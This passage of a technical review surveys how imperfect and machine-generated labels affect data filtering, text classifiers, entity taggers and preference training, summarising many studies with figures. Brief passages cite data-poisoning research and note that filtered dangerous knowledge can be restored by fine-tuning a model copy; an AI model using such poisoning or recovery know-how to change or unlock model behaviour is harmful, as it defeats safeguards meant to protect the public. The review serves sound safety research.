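Rathi and Radford tested the effect of worse labels by flipping a share of the student's labels at random and training models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting corpora. The filter became much less effective. The slowdown in learning medicine followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by about the same factor. The labels had an error rate of 11% before any flips. Going from 11% to 22% therefore reduces the slowdown by about the same factor as going from 22% to 44%, and each extra error does the most damage when the labels are still fairly good.

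Random flips in the labels a student learns from average out if there are enough labels, but flips in the filter's final decisions do not, because every medical token they let through goes into the downstream model's training data. Rathi and Radford flipped the labels the student produced, which probably did more harm than flipping the labels it learned from would have.

### Moving the threshold

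A developer who cannot get a better classifier can still lower the threshold of the current one, which is the score above which it removes a text. This raises recall but lowers precision. In an invented example, medicine makes up 5 billion of a corpus's 100 billion tokens.

| Threshold | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
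| High | 80% | 1% | 1 billion | 94 billion | 0.80 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 0.05 billion | 76 billion | 0.34 |

The lower threshold leaves one twentieth as much medical text as the higher one and still keeps four fifths of everything else, but its F1 score is far worse. A developer who chooses the threshold with the best F1, as Rathi and Radford did for their main results, may therefore remove too little.

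Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained on text filtered at progressively lower thresholds, each of which removed more text. As the threshold fell, the models came closer to the desired combination of poor predictions on medicine and good predictions elsewhere. Heavier filtering also made every model worse on non-medical text, but larger models partly made up for this because they learned more from the remaining text.

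Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can be an effective filter, given enough computation for training. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they varied the threshold only on their best classifier. A poor classifier may give some medical text lower scores than most ordinary text, and removing that text would mean discarding most of the corpus.

The extra removals also come mainly from neighbouring subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia's topic classifier to remove biology from a corpus of its articles, and trained models with 254 million parameters on the rest. A strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, made the model worse at biology than a filter that removed only biology articles. Neither filter hurt predictions on culture, geography or history, but the strict filter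 hurt predictions on the neighbouring sciences so much that the narrow filter offered the better trade-off.

### A strong classifier with a weak teacher

For their third test of bad labels, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers, built on a 13-million-parameter model, on up to half of the labelled data. Each weak classifier labelled the other half, and the 224-million-parameter classifier was trained on those labels. The larger classifier did better on single tokens than the weak one that labelled its data, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation, but it was consistently worse on whole documents.

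One possible reason is that half the training set contains about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents, so the strong classifier has far fewer examples over which to average out its teacher's errors. The test measured only the classifiers' accuracy, so the effect on a downstream model is unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a cheaper source of token labels than the autoencoder. It labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of the text containing it. Classifiers trained on these labels were slightly weaker filters than those trained on the autoencoder's labels, and the gap widened as the downstream models grew.

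### Deep Ignorance: experts, keywords and Llama

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a subject closer to the real concern, biological research that could be misused. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tested them on public multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Experts had already selected about 24,000 relevant research papers while creating those questions. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from part of this collection, then narrowed the list in a second pass to 6,178 keywords that pointed to the subject.

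The strict filter removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8% of the corpus. A looser version passed these documents to a classifier based on ModernBERT-large. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on the experts' papers, on a small Llama model's rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles, and on web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model.

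On a labelled test set, the keywords had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Every web page in the test set was one that the keywords had already flagged, so they could not miss any. The 98% therefore describes research papers and rewritten papers, and does not estimate how much the keywords miss on ordinary web pages, where people may discuss the same things in plainer words.

O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document was removed if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being on the subject. This removed 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, which used 50 billion tokens with extra science and instructions. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Their comparison of filters does not include a model trained on data filtered at 0.5, so it is unclear how much the lower threshold helped.

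The table gives their results as percentages of correct answers. The "separate answers" version never shows the model the options side by side, which makes it harder to guess the answer from their wording.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, separate answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
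| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the target subject, so every filter brought the models close to chance on the version with separate answers. The four filters' scores are too close to rank, because with 868 multiple-choice questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The higher general scores come mostly from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

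A precision of 44% thus did little visible harm to general ability, but the benchmarks may not cover what the filter wrongly removed. O'Brien and colleagues examined a few randomly chosen removals, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from copying. Non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common source of mistakes. Because this error is systematic, a model trained on the filtered corpus may have gaps in its knowledge of the economy and sport of 2020 that tests of common sense would not reveal.

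### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic test set

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that Anthropic built to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from a dangerous-knowledge benchmark.

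On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the small model scored every document, and in one variant Claude then did a second check. The small model worked well alone, but the filter failed completely when the second check was added, and the downstream model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than a model trained without filtering.

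Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. Claude may also have had an advantage on the test set because a version of the same model wrote it. If a document had to fail both checks to be removed, adding the second check could only reduce the number of documents removed. The second check in *Deep Ignorance* did not cause the same harm, possibly because its classifier was trained on real web pages and had a very low threshold.

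They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these did contain the information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but it doesn't measure what the filter missed.

With the small model alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, this removed a third of the score above chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. When the filter was too aggressive, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between a third and a half of the multiple-choice score above chance, but the two studies used different models and questions, so these figures cannot show which labels were better.

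### Do larger models need better labels?

The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with model size, which suggests that filtering with the same labels works better for a large model than for a small one. Shilov and colleagues argue the opposite, citing research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. A larger model trains on a larger corpus, so a filter that misses a fixed share of the subject lets through more documents about it. But poisoning documents are designed to change behaviour, so this research is an imperfect guide to the effect of ordinary pages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend they found could reverse in models much larger than theirs.

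Filtering looks less effective in fine-tuning experiments. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical set-up with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. After document filtering, the smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens of medical articles to match the unfiltered model's loss on them, and the largest needed about 100,000. With token filtering, the largest model still needed only 230,000. Part of this quick recovery probably comes from learning how medical articles are written, since the unfiltered model was not fine-tuned on them. Even so, someone with a copy of the model may need little text to restore its predictions, even when filtering caused a large slowdown in pretraining.

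Glarou and Jaggi raised the figure to about 2.1 million tokens by also using the removed documents. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to predict medical documents worse. This makes false positives more harmful, because the model trains against a useful page instead of just missing it. They removed the 20% of the corpus with the highest medical scores, but trained against only the top 5%. They did not test the method with a less accurate classifier.

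Shilov and colleagues developed a method that works even when some pages on the subject go unflagged. They reserve a small part of the network for the subject, let the flagged pages change only that part, and delete it after training. Unflagged pages on the subject also mainly change the reserved part. They tested the method by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. With their method, the model learned only as much from 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens as it would normally have learned from about 1 million. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method required about 5% more computation.

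Every filter that Rathi and Radford tested depended on annotators far more capable than the downstream models. Gemma 2 9B and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels, while the largest downstream model had 1.8 billion parameters. A company training a leading model may have no stronger annotator, and nobody yet knows how capable an annotator must be for a model of a given size. Rathi and Radford's weak-to-strong test only partly addresses this question, because even the weak classifiers were trained on the strong annotators' labels.

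## Text classifiers and entity taggers trained on LLM labels

Smaller projects use labels more often to train a model than to filter text. A typical developer has a few thousand complaints or news stories, asks a language model to label them, and trains a small encoder on the labelled texts. An encoder reads a text and returns a label or a score without generating text. Most have well under a billion parameters, so they cost little to run on every new text.

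### Accuracy on four tasks

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how training on LLM labels affects a classifier. They trained the encoder RoBERTa-base on up to 5,000 texts per task, first with the dataset's reference labels and then with labels from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Each prompt to Qwen included three worked examples. They trained every classifier five times and averaged the scores.

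Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from Qwen 7B | Labels from Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.0 / 92.9 | 93.3 / 93.3 |
| Online products, by category | 96.3 / 96.2 | 92.7 / 92.9 | 66.1 / 66.6 |
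| Political manifestos, by stance | 83.6 / 79.4 | 71.5 / 60.6 | 66.0 / 41.9 |
| Tweets, hateful or merely offensive | 91.1 / 75.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 | 86.9 / 65.2 |

On film reviews, even the 3B model's labels were good enough. On products, the classifier lost 30 points with one model's labels but only 3.5 with the other's. On the manifestos and tweets, which have very uneven classes, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. With the 7B labels, the classifier lost 7 points of accuracy on tweets but 19 points of macro-F1. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the annotator and the classifier did worst on the rare classes. This is a serious fault in a hate-speech filter, because hate speech is one of the rare classes.

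The classifiers trained on Qwen's labels also stopped improving at a smaller training set size. Lu and Smith attribute this to Qwen's systematic errors, which adding more texts cannot remove.

### Predictions that change from run to run

Classifiers trained on the same labels can have similar accuracy and still disagree about individual texts. Five classifiers trained on reference labels all gave the same class to 82% of the test manifestos. Those trained on the 7B labels all agreed on only 30%, although accuracy varied by little more than a point between runs. The overall score does not show this disagreement, which matters when the label decides what happens to a particular document.

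Lu and Smith conclude that a larger annotator does not fix the instability, but their figures are mixed. Classifiers trained on the 7B labels were less consistent, by Krippendorff's alpha, than those trained on the 3B labels for film reviews and manifestos, but more consistent for products and tweets. One entry also looks wrong, because it shows no variation in accuracy across the five runs with 3B labels on manifestos even though half the predictions changed.

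They suspect, but say they have not proved, that small differences in training matter most where the annotator's labels are least accurate. A simpler explanation may be enough. If the annotator labels similar texts inconsistently, the classifier's scores for them end up near the cut-off, and chance decides which side each one falls on.

### Replacing the doubtful labels

Lu and Smith tried two ways to find the 7B model's bad labels and replace them with reference labels. The first ranks the texts by entropy, a measure of how evenly the 7B model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and replaces the labels of the most uncertain 5% or 25%. The second prompts the 7B model several times with different worked examples, and replaces a label if the answer changes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

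| Task | 7B labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Inconsistent labels replaced | Reference labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Products | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Manifestos | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Tweets | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Replacing uncertain labels did not raise accuracy on the three harder tasks, though it raised macro-F1 by 2 points on manifestos and 5 on tweets. Selecting labels by uncertainty probably caught too few of the errors that mattered. A model that applies the wrong definition of a class will assign wrong labels with high confidence, and a ranking by uncertainty puts those labels last.

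Replacing inconsistent labels worked much better, recovering 57% to 84% of the lost accuracy. The classifiers became about as stable as those trained on reference labels for products and manifestos, but not for tweets.

The method is expensive because the annotator has to label each text several times and someone has to supply a correct label whenever the answers differ. On a hard task, they could differ for a large share of the texts. Lu and Smith did not compare the method with correcting the same number of randomly chosen labels, so some of the gain may come simply from having more correct labels.

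Both annotators are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as models improve. The jump from 66% to 93% on products suggests that it can shrink quickly on an easy task, but performance on the rare classes is a better test of whether it has.

### Errors that a tagger shares with its annotator

An entity tagger marks the names in a text and classifies each one by the kind of thing it refers to. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that taggers trained on a language model's labels scored about as well as that model. The F1 scores they report on four datasets show how much better the same tagger could have scored.

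| Dataset | Language model, prompted directly | Tagger trained on its labels | Tagger trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 entity types) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

They then compared errors one by one. In the invented sentence "Maria Lopez, a keen cyclist, joined the Bank of Valencia," an annotator can miss an entity by leaving "Maria Lopez" unmarked, get a boundary wrong by marking only "Valencia" as the organisation, choose the wrong type by labelling "Bank of Valencia" as a place, or invent an entity by marking "cyclist".

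Merdjanovska and colleagues had the language model label the training sentences and, separately, the test sentences. They trained the tagger, an XLM-RoBERTa-large encoder, only on the labelled training sentences. For each error the tagger made on the test sentences, they checked whether the language model had also made an error in the same place.

| Tagger's error | Share where the language model had also erred |
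|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 81.1% |
| Missed entity | 78.9% |
| Invented entity | 63.4% |
| Wrong type | 55.1% |

These shares probably overstate how many of the tagger's errors came from the language model's labels. Some names are hard for any model, and a tagger trained on clean labels would get some of them wrong too, but Merdjanovska and colleagues did not run the comparison for such a tagger. As a rough check, clean labels cut the tagger's shortfall from a perfect F1 score by between a third and two thirds, depending on the dataset, so a good part of the overlap must come from the labels. The shares also cover only the errors the tagger made, so they don't measure how many of the language model's errors it avoided.

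Omissions probably carry over so often because a tagger must label every word, and an unmarked word counts as ordinary text. An annotator that skips a disease name trains the tagger to label it as ordinary text, which is already the right label for most words. If the annotator consistently skips one kind of name, the tagger learns to skip that kind too. Boundaries also follow rules that a tagger can learn, such as whether to include a title before a surname. But a small model can easily confuse two entity types or mark a word that names nothing even when the training labels are correct, because it has less world knowledge than its annotator.

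The mix of errors depends on the prompt as well as the model. When gpt-oss-120b annotated NoiseBench, wrong entity types made up half the errors under one prompt, while invented entities were the most common error under another. Omissions were the most common error in all three sets of labels for the biomedical texts.

### Leaving suspect labels out of training

Merdjanovska and colleagues used these differences to make training more robust. After a short warm-up, their method finds words where the partly trained tagger's prediction differs from the label. It uses the tagger's confidence to identify which of these labels are probably wrong and excludes them from training. One version checks only words the annotator left unmarked, to catch omissions, and another checks only marked words, to catch invented entities and wrong types.

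The best version for each dataset raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points with DistilBERT, a small encoder, and by 1.2 to 1.6 points with XLM-RoBERTa-large. The largest single gain was 4.6 points, on a set of Wikipedia labels in which 64% of the errors were invented entities. Treating all disagreements alike usually lowered F1, by 10 points for XLM-RoBERTa-large on OntoNotes. Ordinary text is so common that a single confidence threshold removes many correct labels.

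These are modest gains. With DistilBERT, the method recovered 5% to 12% of the performance the tagger had lost by training on a language model's labels, even when the best version was chosen by its test score. In a separate test on NoiseBench, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean labels to remove all the wrong labels and no correct ones, and the tagger then scored almost as well as it did when trained on clean data. The remaining examples were enough to train on, so the difficulty is in finding the errors.

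To choose a version, a developer needs to know which error is most common, and needs some clean labels to measure that. When the most common error is unknown, Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest targeting omissions. This helped on three of the four datasets and slightly lowered the score on NoiseBench.

*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a tagger that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, so that software can black it out. The open model Gemma-4-31B labelled 1,652 of the training texts, but in a separate check it marked only 82% as many entities as a stronger annotator did. To keep the tagger from learning from Gemma's omissions, Graehl made training ignore every word that Gemma had left unmarked. Recall, measured in characters of personal information, rose by 2.8 points, while precision fell by only 0.3 points.

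The remedy requires other training data. Gemma's texts supplied a tenth of the training examples, and the tagger learned from the rest what ordinary text looks like. If training ignored the unmarked words in every text, it would not penalize the tagger for marking too many words.

### What more machine labels buy

Graehl's main tagger also uses XLM-RoBERTa-large and covers 35 languages. Most of its machine labels come from GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's budget models. To see how much the amount of training data mattered, Graehl trained the tagger on three nested sets of windows (short passages of text).

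| Training windows | Change in F1 from the previous set |
|---|---|
| 11,746 | starting point |
| 23,183 | +1.7 points |
| 47,641 | +0.25 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero |

A later version trained on 88,512 machine-labelled texts, up from 38,700, scored 76.3 instead of 74.5 when the words and the type both had to match exactly. Graehl had also changed the sampling and the way the tagger read its input, so the extra labels may not account for the whole gain. The last 2,788 passages made no measurable difference.

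Cost is hardly a reason to stop adding labelled text. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, 50,617 labelling requests cost $52.66 including retries, or about a tenth of a cent each. Training the tagger once costs about $5. If the windows in the nested sets cost the same to label, the second doubling would have added about $25. Even a gain of a quarter of a point may be worth that, if the gain is real.

When Graehl added four corpora with human annotations to the training mix, F1 rose by ten points on human-labelled test texts and stayed about the same on machine-labelled ones. The human-labelled test texts came from the same four corpora, so the tagger had partly learned their conventions. The machine-labelled test instead favours training on machine labels, because models from the same family as the training annotator supplied its first labels. The results for the nested sets come from the machine-labelled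 test, so they mostly show how quickly the tagger learns to agree with its annotators.

Machine labels help taggers handle varied text. An earlier tagger, trained mainly on existing human-labelled corpora and translations, reached an F1 of 86.4 on documents like those in its training data but 42.5 on new judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Graehl then had language models label web pages, court judgments and medical case reports directly. A tagger trained on those labels scored 73.2 on varied text in twenty languages, compared with 52.5 for the earlier one. The reference labels again came largely from language models, which may favour the new tagger, but a 20-point gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

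Fixing one systematic error could help as much as doubling the data. In some of the earlier training text, software had translated English sentences and inserted artificial names, usually with the given name first. Korean puts the surname first, and the tagger labelled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. Correcting the name order in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, without adding new text, raised average F1 over seven languages by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Putting Korean dates into their usual format, also without new text, raised the Korean score by 4.4 to 7.5 points.

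### Sentiment tuples: close to the annotator

*LLM-as-an-Annotator* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder version of the restaurant-review task described at the start, in which the model also has to mark the words that express the opinion. For example, "The pizza was tasty" gives the tuple (pizza, food general, tasty, positive). An easier version leaves out the opinion words.

Gemma-3-27B labelled between 834 and 1,708 training sentences from each of five datasets, which covered restaurants, flights, hotels and online courses. Its prompt contained 0, 10 or 50 human-labelled examples. As in the earlier restaurant study, a majority vote over five runs decided the labels. Hellwig and colleagues then trained T5-base (223 million parameters) on Gemma's labels and the human examples. The table gives average F1 on the five test sets for the harder version.

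| Human-labelled examples | Gemma, prompted directly | T5 trained on Gemma's labels | T5 trained on the human examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 25.4 | not possible |
| 10 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 26.2 |
| All | not run | not needed | 50.9 |

The small model came within about a point of its annotator on average. On the easier version, it trailed by 2.5 to 3 points when the prompt included human examples. The first ten human examples raised the score on the harder version by more than 11 points.

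Gemma scored only 42 on this task, so coming close to it is a limited achievement. Training T5 on the full set of human labels raised its score by another nine points. Hellwig and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the small model and Gemma, but they compared only five pairs of scores, and the nine-point gap was not significant in their test either.

The method also needs real, unlabelled sentences from the same domain. Hellwig and colleagues tried three ways of making new training examples from the 50 human ones, including one that generated more than 20,000. The best of the three scored 32.3, far below T5's 41.8 with real sentences labelled by Gemma.

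Once trained, T5 uses far less energy per sentence than Gemma. In the harder version with 50 examples, Gemma used about 3,000 milliwatt-hours per sentence, counting all five runs. T5 used 12 in its more accurate configuration and 2.4 in a simpler one that scored slightly lower. But Gemma first has to label the training sentences, and T5 has to be trained on them. According to Hellwig and colleagues, this uses less energy overall than labeling everything with Gemma only when there are more than about 2,000 sentences to label.

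## Preference labels from a weaker model

Most questions people ask a chatbot have many acceptable answers, some better than others, so developers often collect comparisons instead of correct labels. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, and training moves the model towards that answer.

The older way to do this starts by training a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then raises the chatbot's scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each pair it computes a margin:

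β × [log (p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log (p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Training raises the margin, with the strongest updates on pairs where it is still low. A wrong label reverses the direction of the update, so the model learns to favour the worse answer.

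### An annotator with 125 million parameters

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) tested whether a very small model could supply these labels. They used 100,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the main experiment, half of the pairs kept their human labels. Tao and Li fine-tuned the annotator, OPT-125M, on the preferred replies in that half, then trained it on the comparisons in that half with DPO.

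For each pair in the other half, they measured how much more likely this training had made each reply, and labelled the reply with the larger increase as better. They then trained larger students on these labels. For comparison, they trained the same students on the same pairs with the original human labels.

A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the students' answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores, which have no fixed maximum.

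| Student | Trained on OPT-125M's labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

The weak labels also gave higher scores for all four OPT students on a second task, summarising Reddit posts. When GPT-4 compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts, each version won about half the time. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. The scores varied enough between splits that this gap could be due to chance, so the evidence that weak labels are as good as human labels is stronger than the evidence that they are better.

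The annotator had learned from 50,000 human labels, so the main experiment saved only half the human labelling. When people labelled a sixteenth of the pairs, about 6,000, the student trained on weak labels scored 4.31 and the one trained on human labels scored 4.37. Both did worse than in the main experiment, although they trained on nearly twice as many pairs.

### Where the weak model and people disagree

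OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. If its errors were random flips of correct labels, then by the earlier formula for random errors, its 50,000 labels would be as useful as about 2,200 correct ones. To test this, Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, which gives the same agreement rate. The OPT-1.3B student trained on these labels scored 3.91, far below the 4.84 it reached with OPT-125M's labels.

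The reward model's scores for the replies in the dataset explain much of the difference.

| Labels | Average score of preferred reply | Average score of rejected reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.77 | 4.23 | 1.52 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 5.63 | 4.39 | 1.23 |
| OPT-125M, where it agrees with people | 5.93 | 3.66 | 2.27 |
| OPT-125M, where it disagrees | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |

OPT-125M's labels differ from the human labels mostly on close pairs, so they keep about 80% of the gap in the human labels. Random flips at the same rate would keep only 21%. The disputed pairs were also harder for GPT-4. When asked about the same pair ten times, it gave its more common answer 84% of the time on agreed pairs and 66% on disputed ones.

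Some of the disagreements also look like human mistakes. In one, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One reply suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other only asked whether the user meant "most nutrients". The crowdworker chose the question and OPT-125M chose the list. The reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher on 44.3% of the disputed pairs and the human choice higher on the other 55.7%. Disputed pairs make up 39.4% of the total, so across all pairs the human labels match the reward model only 4.5 percentage points more often than OPT-125M's labels do (0.394 × (55.7 − 44.3)). The two sets of labels were therefore about equally good by the reward model's scores, the standard that decided the outcome.

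The study's main weakness is that no person compared the finished student models. If OPT-125M and the reward model share a bias that people lack, perhaps toward longer or more direct replies, that bias would appear as an improvement in the results.

A follow-up, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), raises further doubts about the test. It repeated the method with human labels on 30% of the pairs and measured how often a reward model scored the student's answer above one from the student's starting version. The table averages results over four student sizes in each model family.

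| Students and task | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, dialogue | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen, dialogue | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| OPT, summaries | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, summaries | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

The original method again roughly matched human labels, except on summaries with OPT, where the students did not improve on average. But in this replication the weak annotators agreed with the human dialogue labels on only about 52% of pairs. Labels this close to chance should not match good human labels, so either the human labels add little here or the test is barely sensitive to label quality. The students' starting versions had also been fine-tuned on replies chosen by different annotators, so results for different annotators may not share a baseline.

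The new method trains the annotator to give each answer a score directly, which raised its agreement with people to about 64%. It then weights each pair in training by

2 × (σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) − 0.5)

where σ is the function that turns the score difference into a probability. The weight is near 0 for close calls and near 1 for confident ones. This suits an annotator whose errors fall mostly on close pairs, although Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their main comparison changes both the annotator and the weighting.

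### What wrong preferences cost

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much a known rate of label errors harms a model trained on those labels. They had an 11-billion-parameter reward model pick the better answer in each pair, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them with DPO. The same reward model then compared the model's answers before and after DPO.

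When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a 2026 paper on methods that tolerate wrong labels, also reports larger drops at higher error rates. On average across four settings, flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by about 7 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 10.

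Gao and colleagues also found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random errors at the same rate. The apparent conflict with the random-flip test on OPT-125M's labels may come from how each study defined an error. Gao and colleagues counted disagreements with the reward model that judged the outcome, while Tao and Li counted disagreements with people. If, for illustration, the human labels in HH-RLHF matched the judging reward model on 70% of pairs, the other 30% would count as errors under Gao and colleagues' definition.

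| Labels | Agreement with people | Agreement with the judging reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 70% (assumed) |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 65.5% |
| Human, with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 54.2% |

Replacing the human labels with OPT-125M's would then raise the error rate from 30% to 34.5%, which would do little harm. The random flips would raise it to about 46%, which would do serious harm. Both sets of labels agree with people equally often, so the agreement rate doesn't predict either outcome.

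Real preference data often has error rates high enough to matter. Gao and colleagues list earlier studies that found error rates of 19% to 37% for people, 15% to about 41% for language models, and 21% to 37% for reward models.

Training methods can compensate for some of the errors. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1, lowers that weight when the partly trained model contradicts the label, and reverses the label if the contradiction is strong enough. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, a model trained this way outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

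They also proved a limit on how well any method can find the flips. If d is the strength of the true preference, expressed as log-odds, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess from one label is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

If 73% of people would prefer the same answer in a pair, guessing that a given person prefers it is wrong 27% of the time. If 95% would agree, the guess is wrong 5% of the time. No method can therefore reliably repair labels on pairs where people are closely divided, though a model also learns the least from those pairs. A weak annotator's systematic errors may be even harder to repair, because the trained model tends to repeat them.

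### Learning from the gap between two answers

A developer who generates the answers can make them easier to compare by pairing answers that clearly differ in quality. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on such pairs can improve a model even when both answers are worse than what it already writes.

Their simplest experiment treats the number of bold section headings as "quality". Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

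| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation lowered the model's quality towards that of its examples. Training on the comparison taught the model to add more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Training can amplify an annotator's systematic errors in the same way, turning a slight preference for long answers into a large change in the model's behaviour.

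Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had generated answers with models of up to about 70 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, so nobody had to judge the pairs. Training on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

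Labelling pairs by model size is crude, but the labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, so paying for the better annotator brought no overall gain.

They explain the effect with a proof for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine between that direction and the correct one. A student with a cosine of 0.8 is right on about 80% of items. Its teachers might have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, making them right on about 60% and 53%. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it along the difference between their directions. The part of this movement that points the right way is proportional to

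0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

which is positive although both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions these pushes seldom line up with the student's own errors. Training has to stop before they add up.

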